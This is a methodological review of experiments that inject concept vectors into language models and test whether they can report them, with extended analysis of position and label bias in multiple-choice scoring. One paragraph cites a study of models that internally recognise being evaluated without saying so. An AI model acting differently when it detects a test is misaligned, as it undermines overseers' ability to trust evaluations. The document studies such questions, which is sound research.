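Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with three seeds instead of ten. They injected concepts over layers 26 to 53 of the 80 layers in each model. The highest mutual information was 0.92 bits for Llama, with most prompts below 0.6, and 1.19 bits for Qwen-72B. Both maxima occurred at layer 78, so the loss in the final layers also occurs in these larger models.

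These figures are maxima over the same 24 prompts, so the fair comparison is with 1.66 bits. Consistent wrong answers also count towards mutual information, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model identified the concepts correctly. The researchers describe many wrong answers for Llama and a generally weak pattern of correct answers for Qwen-72B, with strong identification of some concepts. Using fewer seeds also allows larger chance differences between list orders. With three sets of five fresh orders, the model that always answers "3" would still appear to give about a third of a bit.

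The prompts affected the larger models differently. The document on how models can introspect raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the yes-or-no question to about 70%, but lowered Llama's from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because Llama then reported an injection in 97% of clean runs. The correlation between mutual information and the rate of "yes" answers in injected runs was 0.68 in the smaller model, but only 0.23 in Llama and 0.19 in Qwen-72B, and neither of the larger models' correlations was statistically significant.

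### A lasting effect or a recognised one?

If the opening message were a long text about bread, a model could later pick "bread" from a list without any insight into its own states, because the text would have left traces in the stored keys and values that match that entry. Lederman and Mahowald raise essentially this objection to the list experiment. They think the experiment strikingly shows that the effects of an injection persist, but not that the model recognises them as effects of an injection.

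Their own experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming its content are separate processes. In one, they let Qwen3-235B name the concept freely and stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it through the reply. The model claimed to detect an injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected at layers 50 to 90. They conclude that the model usually arrives at the concept while writing its reply, under the continuing influence of the vector. They found no significant drop at layers 20 to 40, so some information about the concept can evidently persist after the injection stops.

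In reply, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point to the shuffled numbers, which rule out a mere push towards concept words, and argue that sensing that something is unusual would not be enough to select one of nine concepts. But they accept that the injected representation may simply persist. They call what they observe "concept-specific intervention reporting" and do not claim that the model monitors its own states. They also concede that two separate processes, detection of an anomaly and persistence of the content, could produce all their results.

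Some evidence from their model supports such a separation. With the document on introspection in the prompt, vgel found that injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 53%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20%. Yet in the list test with the same kind of prompt, the model chose these concepts in only 0.4% and 0.2% of the relevant runs, respectively. It could often report an injection without usefully identifying its content. The reverse also occurs, since mutual information is highest under prompts where the model's yes-or-no answers are no more accurate than chance.

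The researchers take the correlation of 0.68 in the smaller model as a sign that detection and identification draw on a common ability. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it relates mutual information to the rate of "yes" answers in injected runs alone. A prompt can raise that rate by making the model say "yes" whether or not there is an injection.

A more direct test of recognition has to offer the model another possible source for the concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding runs in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept but injected nothing into its activations. They then had the model choose between no intervention, an intervention on the text and an intervention on its "thoughts". They found no evidence that the models' reports tracked changes to the activations specifically. Pearson-Vogel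 and colleagues, who did not run such a test, reply that text also changes a model's activations. A model could therefore have access to its state and still be mistaken about what caused it.

### The multiple-choice test on Llama-3.1-8B

An apparently conflicting result comes from the first version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, December 2025). That version reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named injected concepts in 20% of trials under Lindsey's free-naming prompt, but that its performance "collapses" in multiple-choice identification. The March 2026 revision has a different abstract and different experiments.

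They injected ten concepts, including dust, origami, betrayal and recursion, and asked the model to answer with a single letter which of the listed concepts was influencing its thoughts. With ten options, accuracy was 18.2% at the best settings and 2.3% over all settings. With two options, it was 55.6% at the best settings and 24.2% over all settings. The paper's text rounds the best results to 20% and 60%, and describes them as very close to the chance rates of 10% and 50%.

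The overall results are below chance, which suggests that something other than a lack of information lowered them. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged each reply twice, and a reply counted as correct only if it passed both checks. The first checked the letter, and the second checked whether the reply coherently described thoughts or mental states, although the prompt had demanded a single letter. A strict judge could therefore reject a correct letter for not describing any thoughts, and it would also reject garbled text or a denial of having thoughts. If every reply had passed the second check, random guessing between two options would have scored about 50%, rather than the reported 24.2%.

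The lists may also have lowered the score. Every ten-option list contained the same nine distractors, including "Apple" and "Beach", and none of these was ever the injected concept. A preference for "Apple" could therefore only reduce the number of correct answers, so 10% is not a reliable chance rate.

Even the best result, 18.2%, is no evidence that the model identified anything. Hahami and colleagues tried 24 combinations of layer, strength and vector type, and their design allows 20 trials for each. A model guessing among ten options has a 13% chance of getting at least four of 20 (20%) right. If every reply passed the judge, the chance that at least one of 24 such combinations would reach that level by guessing is about 97%.

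But the result does not show a collapse either. The 18.2% on multiple choice came from the same layer, strength and vector type as the best free-naming result, 20%. Correcting for guessing at the paper's chance rate of 10% lowers the multiple-choice result to 9%, but with about 20 trials, the gap between 9% and 20% is only about two trials. The test also used only the model's written answer, so it would have missed the small differences in probability that make up much of the evidence in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

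The same paper reports that the model classified the strength of an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, compared with a chance rate of 25%. The 70% result came from runs in which the strength was always 9, so the correct answer was always "moderate". A model that answered "moderate" 70% of the time regardless of the strength would have scored the same. Accuracy across all settings was 18.3%.

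### Models trained to name or read a concept

Training makes a model far better at free naming but does not necessarily help it answer other questions about the concept. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained Gemma 3 27B on injected concepts and tested it on 50 new ones. They injected concepts only while the model processed the prompt. The trained model named 84.6% of the injected concepts, while the untrained model named none. The trained model also correctly reported that there was no injection in every run without one.

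They then asked whether the injected concept was living or nonliving, without letting the model name it. They tried six concepts: popes, husbands, drunkards, concrete, symbols and spears. The untrained model answered "living" all six times, which gives 50% accuracy without using the injection. The model trained to name concepts answered "living" five times and once broke the rule by writing "Popes". Six trials are too few to measure an ability, but the three nonliving concepts make the constant answer easy to see, because both models would have appeared to succeed if the researchers had used only people.

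Researchers can also train a second model to read the altered model's activations, instead of asking the altered model itself. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, to answer questions about activations given to them as input. The training used about a million examples, some of which were questions with two possible answers.

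*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a forced choice with such a reader to study a model that may internally represent that it is being tested without mentioning it. The researchers gave the reader an activation from that model and asked whether the model believed it was in "evaluation" or "deployment". Because the reader might favour whichever word came last, they asked the question with the words in both orders and averaged the logit difference between the two words. Two orders are enough to put each of two options in each position once, but five orders are not enough to do this for ten options. Averaging does not remove a preference for the word "evaluation" itself, because that preference favours the same answer in both orders.

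In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a reader turns a concept vector into sample texts, and a judge model picks the concept from alternatives of the same genre. This makes the test harder, because vectors within a genre point in similar directions. As a control, the researchers gave the judge texts made from a different vector. For one set of concepts, the judge picked that other vector's concept 97% of the time, which indicates that its choices depended on the texts rather than on a fixed preference.

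When a second model, the reader, picks the right concept from the first model's activations, its success cannot show that the first model recognises its own state. The reader may not even need to find a representation of the answer in the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how such a reader can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text alone. If the text mentions bread, the reader can pick "bread" without finding any sign that the first model was treating bread as the topic. Injecting a concept that the text never mentions removes this shortcut, but the reader could still succeed just because the injected vector persists in the activations.

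The experiments that showed the options to the injected model all used open-weight models, whose activations any researcher can alter. The closest equivalent for Anthropic's larger models is Lindsey's test in which only the judge saw the list, so it doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would pick an injected concept from a list more reliably than Qwen or Llama.

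## Option order and label effects in ordinary multiple-choice questions

Most evidence on position bias and label bias comes from ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the right answer follows from the text and no concept is injected into the model. Researchers can run thousands of these questions and vary the order and labels of the options separately. The same biases can appear when a model chooses from a list of injected concepts, though not necessarily to the same degree.

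### Separating the letter from its place

The simplest test changes the position of the correct answer while keeping the labels in alphabetical order. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran it on MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions. Llama-30B, an early open-weight model from Meta, answered 53.1% correctly in the original order. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D. An instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B showed the opposite pattern, with 38.3% accuracy when the correct answer was always A and 69.1% when it was always D.

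In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) took questions from Chilean teacher exams and swapped the correct answer with whichever option stood at a chosen place. They found that some models were reluctant to choose D, but acknowledge that their test can't show whether these models avoid the letter D or the last place in the list. The bias hardly affected the models' overall scores, because the benchmark spreads its correct answers about evenly over the four places.

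Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. A list might run B, D, A, C, and across the shuffled lists each letter appears at every position. If a model still does better when the correct answer is labelled A, whatever its position, the model has a label bias. Grouping the same answers by position would show any position bias.

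They measured bias by computing the accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D and taking the standard deviation of the four figures. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on MMLU were:

| Labels | Standard deviation (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A to D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| 1 to 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| A to D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
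| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters barely reduced the imbalance, while removing them nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their 20 models and concluded that label bias was the main cause. Position bias was less consistent. Without labels, little bias remained in GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-13B, but a good deal remained in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. In two Llama 2 models, removing the labels slightly increased the bias on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because label bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

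The shuffling result is stronger evidence than the removal result, because removing the labels also changed how the models answered. Without labels, GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option in full, and for the open-weight models, the researchers compared the length-adjusted probability of each option's text. Some of the drop in bias may come from this change. Removing labels can also strengthen a position preference. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, and they put the correct answer first more often when the options had no labels.

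### Position and label bias in newer models

More recent evidence suggests a larger role for position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, replaced the Latin letters on Ukrainian legal questions with Cyrillic letters or digits, in runs that hid the question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option in 9.2% of runs with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so a bias against the letter A cannot explain the low rates. The labels did affect how often the model chose the last option, from 31.0% of runs with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters. Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends primarily on position and secondarily on the label.

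However, all three sets of labels were in their usual order, so the first option always had the first label. A model that avoids the first label, whether A or 1, would give the same result as a model that avoids the first position. Only shuffled labels can separate these two, and Ovcharov's test did not include them. He also used different models and tasks from Zheng and colleagues, so both conclusions may be right.

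The most extensive recent comparison of models is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They moved the correct answers on MMLU to each of the four places in turn and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst place. The models answered directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step", with or without five worked examples in the prompt. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

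| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

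Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is clearly the most biased, but bias does not fall consistently with size among the others. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of its smaller predecessor. The labels stayed in alphabetical order, so the gaps combine position and label bias.

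Worked examples can make the bias much worse, as they did for Qwen3-1.7B, possibly because the correct answers in the examples are unevenly spread over the labels. When there were no examples, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering also had a smaller gap than the ordinary version. This improvement does not reliably carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had gaps of 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic.

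The direct-answer columns are the relevant ones for injection tests, because the model can't reason in text before a researcher reads the label scores at the first output position. A small gap on exam questions may also make a model look less biased than it is. If D is correct, a four-to-one preference for the label A over D changes the answer only if the model would otherwise favor D over A by less than four to one. A model that knows the answer well can therefore have a strong bias and hardly any gap. An injected concept may leave only a weak signal in the activations, and the same bias could then decide the answer.

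### Averaging over orders

The most thorough correction is to ask the question with the options in every possible order and average the probabilities for each option. Four options have 24 orders, but nine have 362,880. Cyclic permutation needs only as many orders as there are options. The researcher moves the first option to the end, asks again, and repeats this until every option has been first. Each option appears once at each position and with each label.

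These cyclic orders keep each option next to the same neighbours, except where the list wraps round. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) found in *SCOPE* that neighbours can matter. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, chose the distractor most similar in meaning to the correct answer 43.6% of the time when it stood next to that answer and 33.4% when it stood further away. Accuracy was 67% in both cases, so these percentages must be shares of the wrong answers. However, Zheng and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced the cyclic orders with other sets that also paired each option once with each label.

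Researchers sometimes use fewer orders than options. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions from scientific papers chose D for 22 of 50 questions. To reduce this bias, *PageRecall* asked each question in the original order, in reverse and in one rotated order, then took a majority vote. Accuracy on a development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, a difference of only two answers. With three orders, no option can appear in all four positions, so some of the bias can remain after the vote.

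### Estimating the bias and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of each label as a product of two factors:

P(label i) = prior(i) × content(option at i) / Z

The prior is the model's preference for a label and its position, regardless of which option appears there. The content factor is the model's preference for the option itself, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

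Take an invented question, "Which planet is the largest?", with the options Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. Suppose the content factor is 50% for Jupiter and 16.7% for each of the others, while the prior is 40% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D. The four cyclic orders then produce these probabilities:

| Place of Jupiter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
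| B | 25.0% | 56.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| C | 28.6% | 21.4% | 42.9% | 7.1% |
| D | 33.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

The model picks Jupiter in the first three orders and option A, a wrong answer, in the last. Jupiter's probability averages 47.7% over the four orders, clearly higher than that of any other answer.

PriDe uses the same four runs to recover the prior, without needing the correct answers. It takes the logarithm of every probability, which turns the product into a sum, and averages each column. Each option appears once in each position, so the content factors add the same amount to every column's average, and any differences between the averages come from the prior. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the prior of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

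Dividing each probability in the last row by the prior and rescaling then gives:

| Label | Before | Prior | Before ÷ prior | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 40% | 0.83 | 16.7% |
| B | 25.0% | 30% | 0.83 | 16.7% |
| C | 16.7% | 20% | 0.83 | 16.7% |
| D (Jupiter) | 25.0% | 10% | 2.50 | 50.0% |

The correction turns a wrong answer into a right one and recovers the original content factor exactly. In practice, PriDe estimates the prior on a small share of the questions, averages the estimates and applies the average to the remaining questions. With four options and a share of 5%, this takes about 1.15 runs per question, compared with four for cyclic permutation. The method mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, as expected if bias determines the answer in close cases.

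PriDe uses the model's probability for each answer label. These probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5-turbo, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers. Such estimates are unreliable for rare labels, since a label that never appears gets a probability of zero, which has no logarithm.

### When dividing by the prior fails

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so PriDe assumes that the bias adds a fixed amount to each label's logit. It also assumes that the order of the options does not affect how the model scores their content. The correction is inaccurate if the bias works differently.

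Suppose the model gives half of its probability to A whatever the options are, and splits the other half according to the content factors from the planet example. The observed probabilities are then an average of two patterns instead of a product. PriDe would estimate a prior of 65% for A and 11.5% for each of the other labels. After division by this prior, Jupiter would get 48% as option D but only 35% as option A, although its content factor is 50% in both cases. The method would therefore overcorrect when the correct answer has the favoured label.

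The prior can also vary between kinds of questions. Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between subjects, but accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. They recommend estimating the prior again in such cases.

Even when every assumption holds, PriDe removes only the preference for labels and positions. If a model favours the word "Jupiter" in any list of planets, that preference stays the same whatever the word's label or position, so it ends up in the content factor. Averaging over orders has the same limitation, so neither method removes a default answer in a concept test.

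### Estimating the bias without a real question

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the bias by replacing the question with something meaningless, such as "N/A". The researcher then divides the model's probabilities for the real question by its probabilities for the meaningless one. If the "N/A" prompt gave 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the four labels, the calculation would be the same as in the last table. According to Jeong and colleagues, the method improved the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by five percentage points on average. It relies on the model having the same bias with and without a real question.

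SCOPE, a method from Jeong and colleagues, relies on a similar assumption but changes the list of options instead of the scores. They ask the model thousands of times to choose among options made of random letters and record how often it picks each place, p(i). They then put the correct answer at place i with a probability proportional to 1/p(i), so it appears most often in the places the model picks least. They also remove the labels or replace them all with the same dash, and tend to place the most similar distractor far from the correct answer.

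The theorem in the paper says that a model with no knowledge would then score exactly 1/m, where m is the number of options. The proof, however, shows only that it would score at most 1/m:

chance accuracy = m / Σ (1/p(j)) ≤ 1/m

If a model picks the first to fourth options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, SCOPE would put the correct answer last 48% of the time, and chance accuracy would be 19.2%. An accuracy of 22% would then be above chance, even though it is below the usual 25% baseline. Putting the correct answer in each position equally often makes chance accuracy exactly 25%, whatever the model's preferences. SCOPE's placement also suits only the model whose preferences the researchers measured, since a different model that always chose the last option would score 48%.

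The position of the correct answer can have a large effect on accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues put the correct answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku seldom chose, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. In a different experiment with the same model, removing the labels lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 67.1%, and randomizing the order lowered it to 64.6%, but doing both lowered it to 23.8%, about chance level. They interpret this as a sign that the model could no longer use shortcuts. It could equally mean that the model had no clear way left to indicate its choice, in which case the score would be weak evidence about its knowledge.

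### From the chosen option to its label

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model must match its answer to the right label. Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this ability symbol binding and measure it by how consistently a model chooses the same option when the options are reordered. Consistency alone does not show that the answers are correct, because a model that always chose the same default concept would also be perfectly consistent.

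*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses a synthetic task to isolate the step from knowing the right option to giving its label. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Every model tested always gave the right colour when it could write the word, but some failed when they had to give the letter, so their errors must have come from the multiple-choice format. A researcher can run the same check before a concept test by stating in the prompt that the concept is "love" and asking for its number. A model that fails this check could represent an injected concept and still answer with the wrong number.

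To find where the label arises, Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the same question twice, once with the correct answer at A and once with it at B. They then copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed from A to B. In the 32-layer model Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the activation at layer 24 changed the answer. This information came mainly through attention in a few middle layers. The score of the correct letter rose most sharply at layers 26 and 29.

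Lieberum and colleagues (2023) had earlier identified some of the components involved in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. These included "correct letter heads", a kind of attention head. Attention heads are units that gather information from earlier tokens, and each layer has several working in parallel. Correct letter heads attend from the last token to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's score. They appear to rely partly on the label's place in the sequence of letters, and they worked less well with labels other than A to D.

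Unfamiliar labels can also make the answer appear in later layers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D in the middle layers and switched to Q, Z, R and X only near the output. Reading only these labels' scores with the logit lens at a middle layer could therefore miss a choice that was already present in another form.

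In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, probes could identify the winning option's place in the list. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, probes at that point in the prompt still identified the winning place but not its new letter, which became readable only just before the answer. They conclude that the models first choose an option and then look up its label.

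The evidence that the models use this early signal is weaker. When Wong and colleagues copied only the part of the activation that the probe reads, doing so right after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, but doing so at the last token before the answer had a large effect. A separate signal at the end of each option, which marks whether that option is correct, was also tied to the label. In Llama, when the letters had moved, transferring this signal between options with the same letter restored 87% of the original score difference, while transferring it between options with the same text restored none. Choice and lookup may therefore overlap more than a strict two-stage sequence suggests.

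### Label tokens and written answers

The score of a label also depends on which tokens the researcher counts. A model may have separate tokens for "A", "a" and "A" with a leading space. If it gives 30% to "B", 28% to "A", 10% to "a" and 2% to "b", then "B" is the top token, but option A has a higher total than option B, 38% to 32%. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which pooling the variants of each label changed the top answer. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that pools variants by adding their probabilities and taking the logarithm of the sum. Adding the logits instead would give a misleading result.

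Digits avoid the problem of upper and lower case, but they create another when the numbering reaches 10. Many models split "10" into "1" and "0", so the score for "1" as the first token combines options 1 and 10.

An even less visible error is to score the answer using different tokens from the ones the model would produce. In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), a study of medical image models, answers followed an opening tag that ended in ">". The scoring program treated ">" and the letter as two tokens, while the model, when writing freely, used a single token for ">A". The text looks the same either way, but the top-scoring letter differed from the written answer for 906 of 1,500 questions.

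Scores at the first position can also differ from written answers because the model doesn't begin its answer with a label. It might start with "The" or with a refusal. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two methods on MMLU:

| Model | First-token accuracy | Written-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% |
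| Mistral 7B Instruct | 53.2% | 53.6% |

When measured by first-token scores, Gemma's accuracy appears little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, also found more bias towards particular options in first-token scores than in written answers. They consider first-token scores especially unreliable for sensitive questions, which models are likely to refuse to answer. Questions about injected thoughts may raise the same problem, since many models deny having any.

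These comparisons involve older models, and the mismatch may well be larger or smaller in current ones. The method is still in use. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), for example, turned off the model's reasoning mode, read the logits of the valid labels and rescaled them to sum to 1. It helps to report the labels' total probability too, because the rescaling hides it. Researchers can also end the prompt with a phrase such as "The number is", which makes a label the natural next token, and compare the scores with written answers on a sample of trials.

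Some commercial models can be scored only on their written answers. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but the interfaces for Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned no probabilities. This matters less in injection experiments, because anyone who can alter a model's activations can usually read its logits too.

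## Option order and label effects when the answer lies in the activations

Most evidence on how order and labels affect answers about injected states comes from location tasks. The model reads a numbered list of sentences or words, the researcher injects a vector into one of them, and the model must say which one. Because the options are places in the text, a correct answer shows that the model used information about where the injection was, but doesn't show whether it could identify the injected concept. These experiments measure label and order effects when the answer exists only in the activations, but none of them offered a list of concepts, so applying their results to concept lists is an inference.

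### When an injection favours "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the shortest possible option list, "yes" and "no", on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Detecting the Disturbance*, the revised version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence such as "The door opens slowly" and asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. In runs without an injection, the logit of "YES" was 3.96 below that of "NO". They subtracted this baseline gap from the gap in each injected run and counted the run as a detection if the remaining difference favoured "YES". With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, accuracy on this measure was 97.3%.

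They then repeated the injections with factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the same layer and strength, the injection moved the model towards "YES" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual ones. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. Injections at layer 8 and beyond moved the answers to both kinds of question slightly towards "NO", by almost equal amounts.

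The apparent detections therefore came from a label bias that the injection itself created. The shift was too small to change the typical answer, since adding 3.19 to −3.96 still leaves "NO" ahead by 0.77 logits. Neither subtracting the clean-run gap nor applying a PriDe prior estimated on clean runs can remove such a bias, because it appears only when the researcher injects something.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report the same correlation in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* but give two conflicting accounts of it. In the main text, they describe −0.006 logits as the average difference between the two shifts and conclude that the yes-or-no test is unreliable in small models. In an appendix, they describe the same number as the shift on the control question alone and conclude that the "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection. The earlier paper supports the main text,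 because the two shifts it lists for each layer are nearly identical.

The result may not hold for other models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections shifted answers to unrelated questions less than answers to questions about introspection. Macar and colleagues found that a simple link between the injected vectors and directions that promote "yes" could not explain detection in the models they studied. According to Hahami and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often to Lindsey's control questions.

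A strong preference for one label can also hide information in the model's confidence. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open-weight models whether their computation had been altered, and none answered better than chance. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial he could score, but its confidence in that answer tended to be lower in altered runs. If one altered and one unaltered run are picked at random, the altered run has the lower confidence 64.7% of the time, counting ties as half.

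### Comparing two injections

A general shift towards "yes" doesn't raise a model's score when it has to choose between two sentences. In their second experiment, Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, for example 7 in the first and 3 in the second, and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. A model that always answers "1" therefore scores 50%. The swap also cancels any preference for "1" that the injections create, as long as that preference is about equally strong before and after the swap.

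Llama reached 83% accuracy with strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, and 73% with strengths of 2 and 6. These are among the best results from 60 combinations of layer and strengths. But each combination was tested on 300 pairs, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain results so far above 50%. Accuracy averaged 47% for injections at layers 15 to 30. The paper says in one place that the model had to be right in both halves, and in another that the score averages the two. The chance rate is 50% only with averaging, because independent guesses would be right in both halves 25% of the time.

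*Introspection Fine-Tuning* uses the same swapped pairs, but its models scored below chance before any training. Averaged over all layers and strengths, accuracy was 30.2% for Llama-1B, 41.6% for Llama-3B and 44.1% for Llama-8B. A model that ignored the injections would score 50%, so these models must often have picked the more weakly injected sentence, unless the scoring marked some answers wrong for another reason. The strongest injections, at a strength of 50, may have disrupted the sentence so badly that the models chose the other one.

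Hahami and colleagues trained the models to locate an injected sentence and tested whether the ability carried over to comparing injection strengths. Llama-1B's average accuracy on the comparison rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they present as a gain of 22 points on an untrained task, one of the paper's main claims. The training did change the model's answers, and accuracy reached 100% at the best setting. But on average, the trained model was about as accurate as one that ignores the injections.

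### Finding the injected sentence

Hahami and colleagues showed the model the same ten sentences in the same order in ten runs, changing which sentence received the injection. They began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and took the number with the highest logit as its answer. Each sentence was the target once, so a model that always chose the same number or sentence would score 10%.

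Accuracy was highest, at 88%, for injections at layer 2 with strength 5. It was 76% at layer 3 with the same strength and 65% at layer 4 with strength 8. Some concepts, including "Origami" and "recursion", reached 100% at particular settings. Because the sentences were always numbered 1 to 10 in order, the experiment can't separate position bias from label bias. The averages over all ten positions also don't show how accuracy varies between them. A model could reach 88% by being nearly perfect at nine positions and never choosing the remaining one.

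Accuracy fell to chance or below for injections at layers 11 to 20. A simpler version with five sentences suggests that this is because a later injection leaves the model fewer layers in which to turn the disturbance into a number. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 shifted their attention most towards the injected sentence, but the answer took much longer to form. The logit lens gave the right number in 28% of runs at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with a chance rate of 20%. The shortage of layers may also help explain some of Ferrara's negative results. In a second set of tests, on three models, he included questions about where the change had occurred and again found no sign of introspection, but he made those changes at layers 8 to 31.

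Informal experiments with the original five-sentence version of the task raise a different problem, which is that the model may have chosen the injected sentence because it seemed unusual or abstract. Qwen2.5-14B picked that sentence 89% of the time when asked where the injected thought was, and 90% of the time when asked which sentence was the most abstract. It rarely picked it when asked which sentence it preferred, so the injection did not simply push the model towards the sentence's number whatever the question. When one sentence contained typing errors and another contained the injection, the model said the injected thought was in the misspelled one 94% of the time. This fits the finding in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models often mistake an odd prompt for an injection.

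*Introspection Fine-Tuning* extends the task to six models from the Llama and Gemma families and to 1,000 concepts. With five sentences and the best layer and strength for each model, Llama-1B stayed at or below the chance rate of 20%, while Llama-3B reached about 65% and Llama-8B about 88%. Averages over all settings were far lower. With ten sentences, they were 14.4% for Llama-3B and 16.8% for Llama-8B, only a little above the chance rate of 10%. Training raised Llama-1B's average from 9.6% to 60.6% when the training examples used concept vectors, but only to 14.9% when they used random vectors.

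### Ten positions under six sets of labels

Zou and colleagues vary both the labels and where they inject the concept vector. Their prompt lists ten unrelated words with labels, such as "TOKEN 0: assess" and "TOKEN 1: explore". They inject the vector at one of these words or, in clean runs, at none. The model must give the label of the altered word or answer "none".

The labels were the digits 0 to 9, the letters A to J or the words "one" to "ten", either in their usual order or shuffled. The first table shows how often each model gave the right label in injected runs:

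| Model | Digits | Letters | Words | Digits, shuffled | Letters, shuffled | Words, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 62.1% | 65.3% | 44.5% | 49.2% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 45.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 30.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 70.5% | 82.1% | 62.4% | 57.6% | 39.0% |

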